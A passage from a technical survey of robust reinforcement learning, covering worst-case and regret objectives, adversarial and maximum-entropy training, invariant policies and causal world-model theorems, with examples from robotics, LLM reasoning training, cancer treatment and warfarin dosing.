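| $\alpha=0.1$ | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| $\alpha=0.05$ | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

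Compared with plain domain randomisation ($\alpha=1$), setting $\alpha=0.1$ lowered the mean by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.05 lowered the mean further and added little protection, perhaps because each update then used only 12 episodes. In another test, a policy trained with a fixed torso mass still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass also varied during training.

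EPOpt only approximates the CVaR over contexts because it ranks single episodes by return. A low return from an unlucky start in an easy context therefore counts as much as one caused by a hard context.

The method is also wasteful, discarding nine of every ten episodes it simulates at $\alpha=0.1$. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a small model on past results to predict which tasks will go badly, then running only those. The selection also favours tasks whose difficulty is uncertain. This reduces simulation but introduces some bias, because the predicted worst tasks are not always the actual ones.

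### Training against a learned adversary

EPOpt requires a list of the parameters that might differ. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) replaced the list with a second neural network that pushes the robot while it moves. They reasoned that many modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, higher friction resembles a force that opposes the motion at the point of contact.

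The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. Training improves the robot's policy for some iterations while the adversary stays fixed, then improves the adversary while the robot's policy stays fixed, and repeats. With the hopper, the adversary learned to push against the motion while the robot was in the air and to reduce the robot's grip when it touched the ground.

The limit on the adversary's force acts much like $\alpha$. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and a higher limit makes the robot practise on worse episodes. If the limit is too high, no policy can succeed and the robot learns nothing.

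Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds. In tests without disturbances, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,854 on a two-legged walker, and the best policy trained without an adversary scored 5,418. On HalfCheetah the scores were 5,444 and 5,093. The two methods scored about the same on the hopper and a swimming robot. When the test changed mass and friction, adversarial training did better for most combinations, so training against forces also helped with changes the robot had never trained on. However, like a rectangular uncertainty set, an adversary that picks a new force at every step can produce disturbances that no fixed context would cause.

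The training aims for an equilibrium in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that such an equilibrium is hard to find with deep networks, and proposes rewarding both sides for acting randomly. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), variants of Pinto and colleagues' method did poorly on both safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary grew too strong for the driver to recover. Results were better and more consistent when the adversary's reward was partly cooperative and training averaged over past policies.

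### Minimax regret

Regret is another name for the loss in the bounds for domain randomisation: the best achievable return in a context, written $V^*(c)$, minus the policy's own return. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{c\in\mathcal U}\ \big[V^*(c)-V(\pi,c)\big].$$

The worst-case objective of the previous section, also called maximin, looks only at the returns themselves. The two can disagree:

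| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 10 | 1 | | |
| Policy A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Policy B | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Maximin picks A, which gives up 5 in context 1 to gain 0.1 in context 2. Minimax regret picks B. If the contexts are equally likely, CVaR also picks A for every $\alpha$ below 0.51.

The maximin choice depends on how high the returns are in each context, even where the agent can't influence them. If the return in context 2 were 10 higher whatever the agent did, the maximin choice would change to B. The regrets would stay the same, because the best achievable return in that context would also rise by 10.

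A regret objective also rewards a policy for finding out the context. In the earlier two-button problem, never trying the right button gives both the best average and the best worst case, but trying it once gives lower maximum regret.

### Choosing environments by regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses regret to choose an agent's training environments. An adversary network builds the environments, for example by placing walls in a maze. If the adversary is trained only to minimize the agent's return, it walls off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary trained to maximize regret has to build mazes that can be solved but that the agent still fails.

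Regret depends on the best achievable return, which Dennis and colleagues estimate with a second agent that trains in the same environments and is allied with the adversary. The estimated regret is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. Once the first agent can solve the simple mazes, only harder ones produce regret, so the difficulty rises with the agent's skill. Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with domain randomisation or a maximin adversary.

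Dennis and colleagues also prove a guarantee for tasks that end in clear success or failure. It assumes that the gap between the lowest successful return and the highest failing return is larger than the spread of returns within either group. A policy that fails a solvable task then has a regret of at least this gap, while a policy that succeeds on every solvable task always has a smaller regret. If some policy can succeed on every solvable task, minimax regret therefore selects a policy that does.

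The guarantee applies to true regret, but regret estimated from the second agent's return may be too low. Suppose the second agent has learned to earn only 4 in context 1 of the table, although 10 is possible. Policy A then appears to have no regret anywhere, while B has a regret of 0.1 in context 2, so A looks better by this estimate. If both agents fail a maze, the estimated regret is zero whether or not a solution exists, so the adversary has no incentive to build that maze again.

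Chance can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of regret. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the second agent's best run with the first agent's average run. If an environment gives a reward of 10 or 0 on a fair coin toss, the best of four runs averages 9.4 and a single run averages 5. The estimated regret is then 4.4, although no policy could do better than the first agent's.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

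A much simpler way to prepare for disturbances is to make the policy act randomly. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for the entropy $\mathcal H_\pi$ of the agent's choice of action, which is highest when it picks all actions equally often:

$$J(\pi;P,r)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H_\pi(s_t)\Big].$$

A robot trained in this way learns many routes to its goal and practises recovering from its own random moves. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, connected this to a worst-case objective. For positive rewards, the connection takes the form

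$$\min_{\tilde P\in\mathcal P_\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,\tilde P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\ \ge\ T\,e^{\,J(\pi;P,\bar r)-\varepsilon},\qquad \bar r=\tfrac1T\log r+\mathcal H(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $\mathcal H(s'\mid s,a)$ is the entropy of the next state. Maximising the entropy objective with the reward $\bar r$ thus raises a lower bound on the worst return over the set $\mathcal P_\varepsilon$.

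Eysenbach and Levine incorrectly state the bound without the $-\varepsilon$. In a one-step problem with one state and two actions that both earn 10, their formula gives a lower bound of 20 on a quantity that equals 10.7. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, subtracting $\varepsilon$ does not change which policy maximises the bound.

The set contains every transition function $\tilde P$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{P(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde P(s'\mid s_t,a)}\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

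The left side grows when transitions that were likely in training become rare. Halving the probability of each of these transitions adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ per step. Because $\varepsilon$ limits the total, the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the set consists of all shifts of the expected next state up to a certain distance. A more random policy allows a larger $\varepsilon$ for the same bound, so weighting entropy more heavily increases robustness.

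This result has two limits. First, the policy is robust for the reward $r$ only if it trains on $\bar r$, and computing $\bar r$ requires knowing how random the dynamics are, unless they are equally random everywhere. Second, the bound can be far below the actual return, so the theorem helps to explain why randomness protects a policy but may not give a useful estimate of how much. Suppose that the reward is constant, the agent chooses between two actions at random, and each step leads to the intended state with probability 0.97 and to each of three others with probability 0.01. If $\varepsilon$ is just large enough for the set to contain the training dynamics, the bound for ten steps is about five millionths of the actual return.

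In experiments, maximum-entropy training can make a policy much more robust. *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems* (Eysenbach, 2021), a summary for general readers, describes a simulated robot that had to insert a peg while an adversary moved the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies always succeeded when the hole moved by up to 1 centimetre. When it moved by up to 2 centimetres, the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95 per cent of trials, while the ordinary policy almost never succeeded.

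### Shrinking the uncertainty set during an episode

A policy is needlessly cautious if it keeps guarding against contexts that its own experience has ruled out. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) therefore shrinks the uncertainty set as evidence arrives. In its example, a robot arm has to put a peg into one of two boxes, and the nearer box takes only small pegs. The arm cannot determine the peg's size before trying to insert it, but it can determine how strongly its motors respond after a few movements. It should therefore adapt to the motors while staying cautious about the peg's size.

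SIRSA starts each episode with a given range for every hidden parameter. At every step, several networks estimate the parameters from recent experience. SIRSA then centres the new range on the mean of the estimates and sets its width by how much the estimates differ. The policy receives the current range as an input. To train the policy, SIRSA draws contexts from the range, predicts the return in each with another network, and improves the average predicted return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of those contexts.

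In a simple navigation task, the better policy depended on which parameter was unknown. When it was the size of an obstacle, which the agent could measure only by hitting it, a cautious policy had a better worst case than one that estimated the context and maximised its average return (39.4 against 37.7). When it was the agent's speed, which a single step revealed, the estimating policy did better (37.9 against 37.3).

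The next table compares SIRSA with its parts on two harder tasks. The researchers tested every policy on 20 new ranges with 50 contexts each. "Worst" is the lowest return among the 50, and all numbers are means over ten training runs.

| Policy | Peg, worst | Peg, average | HalfCheetah, worst | HalfCheetah, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, full training range | 43.2 | 75.1 | 2,272 | 2,717 |
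| EPOpt, given the starting range | 70.6 | 96.9 | 3,806 | 4,477 |
| Estimates context, maximises average | 73.7 | 101.3 | 3,774 | 4,393 |
| SIRSA | 83.4 | 109.5 | 4,146 | 4,872 |
| Given the true context | 78.2 | 122.0 | 4,246 | 4,851 |

Much of the gain over EPOpt came from giving the policy the starting range. Estimating the context and being cautious about the remaining uncertainty added more, and SIRSA's worst-case performance came within the margin of error of a policy given the true context. On a simulated four-legged robot, however, nearly all methods did about equally well. The comparison also used the best of four values of $\alpha$ for each method with this setting.

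SIRSA still worked when the context changed every 50 steps, with a return of 4,913 on HalfCheetah against 4,277 for the policy that estimated the context and maximised average return. It also did better than the purely cautious methods when the true context lay outside the starting range. But its shrinking range isn't guaranteed to contain the true context, because if all the networks make the same mistake, they agree and the range narrows around the wrong value.

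### Weighting hard problems in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models usually treats all practice problems alike, so easy and common ones dominate the average. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort mathematics problems into groups by how often the current model solves them, and regroup them as it improves. With $L_b$ for the average training loss in group $b$ and $B$ groups, their method approximately minimises

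$$\frac1\eta\log\sum_{b=1}^{B}e^{\eta L_b}.$$

This quantity is at least the worst group's loss and at most $(\log B)/\eta$ above it. Minimising it weights each group in proportion to $e^{\eta L_b}$. For two groups with losses of 1 and 3, the weights are 45 and 55 per cent at $\eta=0.1$, and 12 and 88 per cent at $\eta=1$. Increasing $\eta$ therefore moves the weighting from nearly equal across groups towards the worst group alone.

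Three Qwen3 models were trained on about 14,000 problems and scored by how often at least one of eight attempts was correct. Group weighting raised this rate from 50.7% to 55.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model. A second method achieved similar gains by keeping the weights equal and giving hard problems more attempts during training, with the average fixed at four per problem.

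These scores are averages over benchmarks, so they do not measure worst-case performance. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, first-attempt accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9 to 39.6 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent when weighting fixed groups. The method targets worst-group accuracy only indirectly, because its weights depend on the training algorithm's loss and not directly on the share of wrong answers.

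### Scheduling cancer treatment

The drug abiraterone holds back prostate cancer cells that are sensitive to it, but continuous treatment lets resistant cells take over. Pausing the drug allows sensitive cells to recover and compete with the resistant ones. In a pilot trial, doctors paused treatment when PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, fell below half its starting value, and resumed when PSA returned to its starting value.

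*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains policies to make this decision every month for up to 65 months. The hidden context is the patient's starting number of each kind of cell, how strongly the two kinds compete and how fast they grow. A recurrent network receives only past PSA values and treatments. The reward is the number of months before the tumour exceeds its starting size by 20 per cent.

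The first policy maximised the average over simulated patients. On 1,000 new simulated patients, it achieved 50.35 months, compared with 29.58 for the doctors' rule and 15.81 for continuous treatment. It used the drug in 30 per cent of months, about as often as the doctors' rule did. But it achieved only 32.96 months when PSA readings had random errors of up to about 20 per cent. A second policy, trained with such errors, achieved 44.49 months.

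To train a third policy, the researchers added an adversary that could change the competition and growth parameters. Each month, the adversary picked the most harmful of 32 variants with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the variant was random. The objective is therefore an average at $\rho=0$ and assumes the worst choice every month at $\rho=1$. Training with $\rho=0.25$ gave 46.57 months against an adversary of the same strength, compared with 39.12 for the first policy. When the dynamics did not change, training against the adversary lowered the result by only 1.58 months.

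In a harder test, all three policies were trained on a broad synthetic population and then used to treat 32 simulated patients whose tumours matched clinical records. The table shows the average number of months without progression.

| Test condition | Doctors' rule | Trained on the average | Trained with PSA errors | Trained with adversary, $\rho=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors or changes | 25.3 | 48.6 | 43.5 | 46.0 |
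| PSA errors | 16.2 | 26.9 | 42.1 | 31.9 |
| Adversary, $\rho=0.25$ | 16.9 | 34.0 | 38.4 | 43.3 |
| Adversary, $\rho=1$ | 10.1 | 13.6 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

Each kind of robust training also helped against the problem it did not cover. Training with PSA errors even gave the best result in the table against the strongest adversary.

The learned policy's lead over the doctors' rule depends on what counts as progression. If growth counts only while the patient is taking the drug, time to progression is 52.60 months under the rule and 53.79 under the learned policy, which then does no better than withholding the drug whenever the protocol permits. The main results also count growth during pauses, because that growth exposes the patient to a larger tumour too. All these results come from a simulator with one model of how the cells compete, and no one has yet treated a patient with these policies.

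## When an invariant policy is the best worst-case policy

The objectives compared so far weight the contexts differently, but all of them let the policy use everything it observes. An invariant policy instead ignores any feature whose relation to the reward changes between domains. Ignoring information usually lowers the reward, but Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions no other policy has a better worst case. In their setting, the agent observes some features, acts once and receives a reward.

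### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a system by one assignment for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention replaces some of the assignments and leaves the others as they were. Setting an action regardless of the context, written $do(a)$ earlier, is one example. A new domain is another, because it changes how the features or the hidden variables arise. With $X$ for the observed features, $U$ for the hidden variables, $A$ for the action and $R$ for the reward, the model for policy $\pi$ in domain $e$ is

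$$U:=s_e(X,U,\epsilon_U),\quad X:=h_e(X,U,\epsilon_X),\quad A:=g_\pi(X,\epsilon_A),\quad R:=f(X,U,A,\epsilon_R),$$

where no variable may cause itself, directly or through others. The subscript $e$ appears only in the first two assignments. Two hospitals may therefore treat different patients, and a symptom may indicate different things in each, but identical patients who get the same dose respond in the same way in both.

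The action depends only on $X$ and chance, so records of past decisions are free of the confounding described earlier, where the doctor knew the severity of each case but the files omitted it. Here the hidden variables instead distort the relation between the features and the reward. Saengkyongam and colleagues also assume that every combination of feature values can occur in every domain, so their theorem does not cover feature values that never occur in training.

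They score a policy by its worst-case expected reward over all possible domains, while the training data come from only some of these domains.

### Invariant sets of features

The paper's running example is the earlier two-feature problem with the flipped correlation. The domain changes how $X^1$ reflects the hidden cause $U$. It also shifts the average of $X^2$ but doesn't change how $X^2$ affects the reward.

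A set $S$ of features is d-invariant if, when the policy uses only the features in $S$, knowing the domain would not improve a forecast of the reward that already uses those features.

The exact definition uses a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and from a node $e$ to every variable whose assignment differs between domains. Let $\mathcal G^S$ be this graph without the arrows from features outside $S$ to the action. Then $S$ is d-invariant if

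$$R\ \perp\!\!\!\perp_{\mathcal G^S}\ e\ \mid\ X^S,$$

which means that $S$ blocks every path between $e$ and $R$, whatever the direction of the arrows along it. A variable on a path is a collider if the arrows on both sides of it point towards it. The set $S$ blocks a path if some variable on it is in $S$ and is not a collider, or if the path has a collider and $S$ contains neither the collider nor anything that the collider influences.

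In the example, $\{X^2\}$ is d-invariant. It blocks $e\to X^2\to R$ because $X^2$ lies on that path and is not a collider. It also blocks $e\to X^1\leftarrow U\to R$ because $X^1$ is a collider outside the set. Adding $X^1$ opens the second path, since once we know $X^1$, we can infer more about $U$ by learning the domain. The larger set is therefore not d-invariant. The empty set is not d-invariant either, because it leaves the path through $X^2$ open.

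A feature can depend on a hidden cause and still belong to an invariant set. For example, if a third feature depended on $U$ in the same way in every domain, the policy could safely use it.

If a set $S$ is d-invariant, the expected reward of each action given $X^S$ is the same in every domain. The best policy that uses only $X^S$ is therefore also the same in every domain, and a learner can find it from the training domains.

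### What the theorem guarantees

Let $\pi^*$ be the invariant policy with the highest average reward over the training domains. If a d-invariant set exists, $\pi^*$ does at least as well in every domain, including unseen ones, as any policy that always takes the same action. If, in addition, every hidden variable affects the reward directly and some domains cut the link between the unstable features and the hidden variables, then no policy, invariant or not, has a higher worst-case reward than $\pi^*$. An unstable feature, such as $X^1$, is one that cannot belong to any d-invariant set.

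The main step of the proof is to show that, for any policy $\pi$ and any domain $e$, there is a domain $f$ in which $\pi$ earns no more than $\pi^*$ earns in $e$. By the last premise, we can choose an $f$ that has the same distribution of features as $e$, but in which the unstable features carry no information about the hidden variables. Reacting to the unstable features therefore doesn't help in $f$, so $\pi$ earns no more there than $\pi^*$, the best policy based on stable features. And $\pi^*$ earns the same in $f$ as in $e$, because the stable features have the same distribution and the same relation to the reward in both domains. The worst case of $\pi$ is therefore no better than that of $\pi^*$.

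### What fails without each premise

Suppose the hidden cause is more common in some domains than in others, as when one hospital has more patients with a certain gene. The path $e\to U\to R$ contains no observed variable, so no set of features can block it. No invariant set exists, so the method returns no policy.

An invariant set is also missing if the domain affects the reward directly, for example because one hospital has better nursing and all its patients recover faster. This need not change which drug is best. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, therefore require only that the difference in expected reward between actions stays the same. Equivalently, the expected reward of action $a$ given the features must have the form

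$$\psi(x,a)+\nu(x,e),$$

where the part that varies with the domain does not depend on the action. In their example, $e$ is 1 or −1, $X=eU+\text{noise}$, and the reward is $2e+X+U+T(1+X)$ plus noise, where $T$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others. Treatment adds $1+X$ in both domains, so the best rule based on $X$ is to treat whenever $X$ is above −1. On a sample from this model, a test of full invariance rejected $X$ with a p-value of 0.01, while a test of the weaker condition gave 0.64.

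They prove a similar pair of guarantees under this condition, but measure reward relative to a fixed baseline action, because no policy can control the $\nu(x,e)$ part of the reward. They also take the worst case only over domains that share the test domain's feature distribution. The learner needs a sample of features from the test domain, but no rewards, to choose between invariant sets.

The premise about hidden variables ensures that one largest invariant set contains all the others, so the best set in training is also the best elsewhere. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example where the premise fails, with four features and two hidden variables that influence the features but not the reward. Features 1 and 4 together form an invariant set, and so do features 2 and 3, but no set of three or more features is invariant. One pair may be better in training and the other in deployment,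 so the training data cannot show which to use. A policy based on either pair still does at least as well as always taking the same action.

The premise that some domains cut the link is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose that $X^1=k_eU+\text{noise}$, where $U$ and the noise are standard normal, that both actions respond equally to $X^2$, and that $k_e$ is always between 0.5 and 1. Following the sign of $X^1$ then earns at least 0.36 more per decision than ignoring it in every domain. The invariant policy ignores $X^1$, so its worst-case reward is lower. The 2023 paper makes the same point with an example whose coefficients are between 0.9 and 1, where the unstable features help in every domain and a policy should therefore use them.

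So the theorem applies to designers who already believe the unstable features could become worthless in deployment. Even then, it concerns only the worst case, and a policy that uses $X^1$ may perform better on average if domains where those features are worthless are rare. For shifts of limited size, *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) offers an alternative that does not rely on invariance. The user specifies a class of plausible causal models, similar to the uncertainty set in a robust MDP, and the method evaluates policies against that class.

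All of this assumes that the invariant sets are known. They can be learned from data only if every set that looks invariant in the training domains is invariant in all domains. If $k_e=1$ in every training domain, $X^1$ looks stable, so the learner accepts it and fails after the flip, as ordinary training does. More records from the same domains do not help, because $k_e$ is 1 in all of them. Learning also requires that no two causal influences cancel exactly. If two did cancel, a set could look invariant even though the graph contains an open path.

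### When pooled training is enough

The worst-case problem needs no special method if the full set of observed features $X$ blocks every path between the domain and the reward. The expected reward of each action given $X$ is then the same in all domains, and so is the best action. Pooled training, which ignores the domain labels, finds a policy that is optimal in every domain and therefore in the worst one. With enough data, training on a single domain would also find such a policy.

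In the example, this would happen if the agent could measure $U$. The feature $X^1$ would then not help predict the reward, so its changing correlation with $U$ would not matter. Invariance matters only if a relevant variable is hidden and its relationship to the observed features changes between domains. Measuring the hidden cause, for example with a genetic test, removes the problem without discarding any information.

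Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows without limit, pooled training approaches the best worst-case reward if its reward estimates become accurate for all feature values at once. A model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation, may never meet this condition.

### Testing invariance on logged data

A learner usually has to discover which sets are invariant, and comparing average rewards across domains can wrongly reject an invariant set. Suppose the records come from two domains, with $k_e=1$ in one and $k_e=-1$ in the other, and the old policy followed the sign of $X^1$ nine times out of ten. For any given value of $X^2$, the average reward in the records is then 0.90 higher in the first domain. The set $\{X^2\}$ looks unstable, but the difference comes only from the old policy's use of $X^1$, which corresponds to the path $e\to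 X^1\to A\to R$ that $\mathcal G^S$ leaves out.

The remedy is to make the records resemble those of a policy that uses only the features in $S$. Each record gets the weight

$$\frac{\pi^S(a\mid x^S)}{\pi^0(a\mid x)},$$

where $\pi^0$ is the old policy and $\pi^S$ is the policy used for the test. If $\pi^S$ tosses a fair coin, the decisions that followed $X^1$ get a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ and the others a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. After reweighting, the average reward given $X^2$ is the same in both domains. As with the hospital files, this works only if the old policy tried every action at least occasionally.

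The full test first draws a subsample of the records from each training domain, favouring records with high weights. It then pools the subsamples and fits a model that predicts the reward from $X^S$. Finally, it compares the prediction errors between domains with the Kruskal-Wallis test, a standard rank-based test, and rejects the set if the errors differ systematically. The proof that the test rarely rejects an invariant set requires the subsample size to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records, so the test leaves much of the data unused.

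A test policy that chooses actions by coin toss is poorly suited to detecting that $X^1$ is unstable. When $X^1$ is positive, action 0 earns more in the first domain than in the second, and action 1 earns less. These differences cancel when averaged over both actions. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore either test each action separately and correct for the number of tests, or search for the policy that makes the instability easiest to detect. For the search, they use half of the records to find the policy and the other half to run the test.

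Among the sets that pass, the learner picks the one whose best policy has the highest estimated reward. Checking every subset of 10 features takes 1,024 tests, and each extra feature doubles the number. For larger problems, the suggested options are to discard unpredictive features first or to search greedily.

A set passes the test unless the data provide enough evidence that it is not invariant. With few records, an unstable set will often pass, which is a more dangerous mistake than rejecting an invariant one.

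### Simulations and warfarin dosing

The simulations used the two-feature problem with three actions and randomly drawn coefficients. In the first, the researchers gave the learner the information that only $X^2$ was invariant. They trained one policy on $X^2$ and another on both features, using 10,000 records from either two or six domains, and measured regret in many unseen domains. The invariant policy's regret stayed bounded, while the other policy's could become much larger in domains far from the training ones. The model predicts this because the invariant policy forgoes only what $X^1$ could reveal about $U$, and $U$ varies equally in all domains. A policy that draws the wrong inference from $X^1$ can also choose the wrong action when $X^2$ is large, and the resulting loss has no limit.

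In the second simulation, the learner had to find the invariant set itself. The simulation ran the test 500 times at each of five sample sizes between 1,000 and 81,000 records. The test accepted $\{X^2\}$ at a high rate at every sample size, and accepted the three other subsets less often as the data grew. With the same total number of records, the test detected unstable sets better with six training domains than with two.

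The study with real data concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies from patient to patient. The data cover 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents and include each patient's best dose. The action was a low, medium or high dose, and the reward was higher the closer this dose was to the patient's best one. The researchers used the ten best predictors of the dose as features: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic. Because the data do not include the continent, they sorted the research groups into four clusters by the racial composition of their patients and treated each cluster as a domain. They simulated past dosing decisions with a policy based on body mass index. They then trained on three clusters and tested on the fourth, and repeated this with each cluster as the test set.

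They compared three ways of choosing features:

- take the 20 sets that looked most invariant, and keep the three of these with the highest estimated reward;
- keep the three sets with the highest estimated reward, whether invariant or not;
- use all ten features.

All three performed about equally well in every cluster, so the invariant method neither improved nor reduced performance here. One possible reason is that the features included the two genetic factors, so little relevant information was hidden. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the clusters may not differ much.

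They then made the problem harder by removing the genetic factors from the features and adding an artificial feature computed from them. The relation between this feature and the genes varied between clusters, like that between $X^1$ and $U$. The invariant method now got higher rewards than the two others in most test clusters, and almost as high as a version that knew which feature was artificial. The exception was cluster 3, where the invariant method failed to exclude the artificial feature, possibly because the three training clusters were too similar to show that the feature's relation to the genes varied. This explanation fits the premise that training domains must vary enough.

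A further analysis of this experiment grouped the feature sets by how well they predicted reward in training. Within each group, sets that looked more invariant tended to do better in the new cluster. The p-value may therefore be useful as a graded measure of invariance, even if no set is perfectly invariant.

The experiment shows that the method can work when the problem it was designed for is present. But the researchers introduced that problem themselves, so the experiment gives no evidence of how often the problem occurs in medicine.

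### Low regret under every shift requires a causal model

An invariant policy can have the best worst case and still do much worse than possible in an ordinary domain. In the two-feature example with $k_e=1$, ignoring $X^1$ loses 0.56 per decision. Low regret in every domain is a higher standard. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that meets it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

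The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent can keep control of the outcome under all disturbances only if it accounts for what influences the outcome, what influences those influences, and so on.

The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for an infection without examining them. The right decision earns 1 and the wrong one 0, so the doctor should treat whenever the chance of infection is above one half. To find the infection rate $p$ implied by the doctor's decisions, an observer announces that a randomly chosen share of patients has just been cured, and raises this share until the doctor stops treating. If the doctor stops at 37.5 per cent, then $0.625\,p=0.5$, so $p=0.8$.

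The same method shows the direction of causation. The observer announces that all patients have also received a drug that removes fever, and looks for the switching point again. If fever is only a symptom of the infection, the switching point stays at 37.5 per cent. If it moves, fever must influence the infection. Records of fever and infection occurring together are not enough to distinguish these cases.

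If an agent is imperfect, an observer can recover only an approximate model from its decisions. If the doctor's regret is at most 0.02, the doctor can decide wrongly only when the chance of infection is between 0.49 and 0.51, so the observer's estimate of $p$ is off by at most about 0.016. In general, Richens and Everitt show that when the regret is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to it, and that weak causal links may be lost. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct model can find a low-regret policy for every such shift.

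The theorem has several premises:

- The agent makes one decision, which does not change the parts of the environment that determine its reward.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so some shifts require a change of behaviour.
- The agent has low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, hidden ones included, and under every random mixture of them. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it by a fixed rule, such as adding 2.
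- The agent is told which shift has occurred.

It also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments, such as those where a variable changes the variance of the reward but not its average.

The experiments described so far test for much less than low regret under every intervention. A robot that copes with changes in friction and mass may still fail when something else in its environment changes. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still implies some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not determine how much.

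Here, "learned" means that an observer who knew the agent's policy under every possible shift would have enough information to reconstruct the model. The theorem does not establish that the agent stores the model in a recognisable form or uses it to reason. A table listing the right policy for each shift would also satisfy the theorem.

Training data that show only that fever and infection occur together do not determine which causes which. The result therefore implies that no algorithm can use such data to guarantee low regret under all shifts without further assumptions. Data from the new domain can help even if they contain no rewards. For instance, if a shift in the infection rate also changes how many patients have fever, that is evidence that infection causes fever.

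Low regret is even harder to achieve when the agent does not know whether $k_e$ is 1 or −1. Reacting to $X^1$ gains as much in one domain as it loses in the other, so every policy has a regret of at least 0.56 in at least one of them. An agent that makes a single decision without knowing the domain therefore cannot meet the theorem's premise here, no matter how much causal knowledge it has. The invariant policy has a regret of exactly 0.56 in both domains, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret, and the agent can follow it without knowing $k_e$.

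### Sequential problems

An agent can do better than the invariant policy if it makes many decisions in the same domain and observes its rewards. After some trials it can tell whether $X^1$ rises or falls with the hidden cause, and from then on it can earn 0.56 more per decision than the invariant policy in either domain. The theorem of Saengkyongam and colleagues compares policies that use only the current features, so it does not rule this out. They leave learning within a new domain to future work, along with problems in which actions have long-term consequences.

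The theorem of Richens and Everitt also does not cover ordinary MDPs, where an action affects later rewards by changing the state. They expected that the theorem could be extended to such cases, since excluding them mainly simplifies the proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves such an extension for agents whose actions affect their environment and shows how to apply it to partially observable MDPs.

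A related result concerns many goals instead of many domains. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent with low regret on a sufficiently rich set of multi-step goals in one fixed environment must have learned the environment's approximate transition probabilities. The goals must take several steps because an agent can be optimal for immediate results without knowing these probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires only low average regret, rather than low regret on every goal, and allows randomised policies. Without further assumptions, an agent's behaviour still does not reveal counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in the same episode had the agent acted differently.

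Most of these theorems assume that the agent is given its task or domain. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that have to infer a hidden context from experience, like those in this report's earlier examples. Such an agent observes only its own trajectory, so its memory must contain any knowledge of the environment that it needs to act competently. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could use such knowledge. It represents shifts as interventions on a causal model and plans with a joint belief over the current state and the domain, much as the controller of the scalar system kept a probability for each value of $a$.

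## Learning invariance from several training domains

Searching for invariant sets means testing combinations of named features. This is feasible for ten clinical measurements but not for a camera image, which has thousands of pixels that mean little individually. A learner that works from images has to construct its features and identify which ones keep their relation to the reward. Several training domains can help, because a relation that holds in one domain but fails in another is not invariant.

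### One predictor for every domain

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides a prediction model into two parts. A representation $\phi$ turns an observation into features, and a predictor $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, state the objective for linear predictors. With $L_d$ for the average prediction error in domain $d$, its general form is

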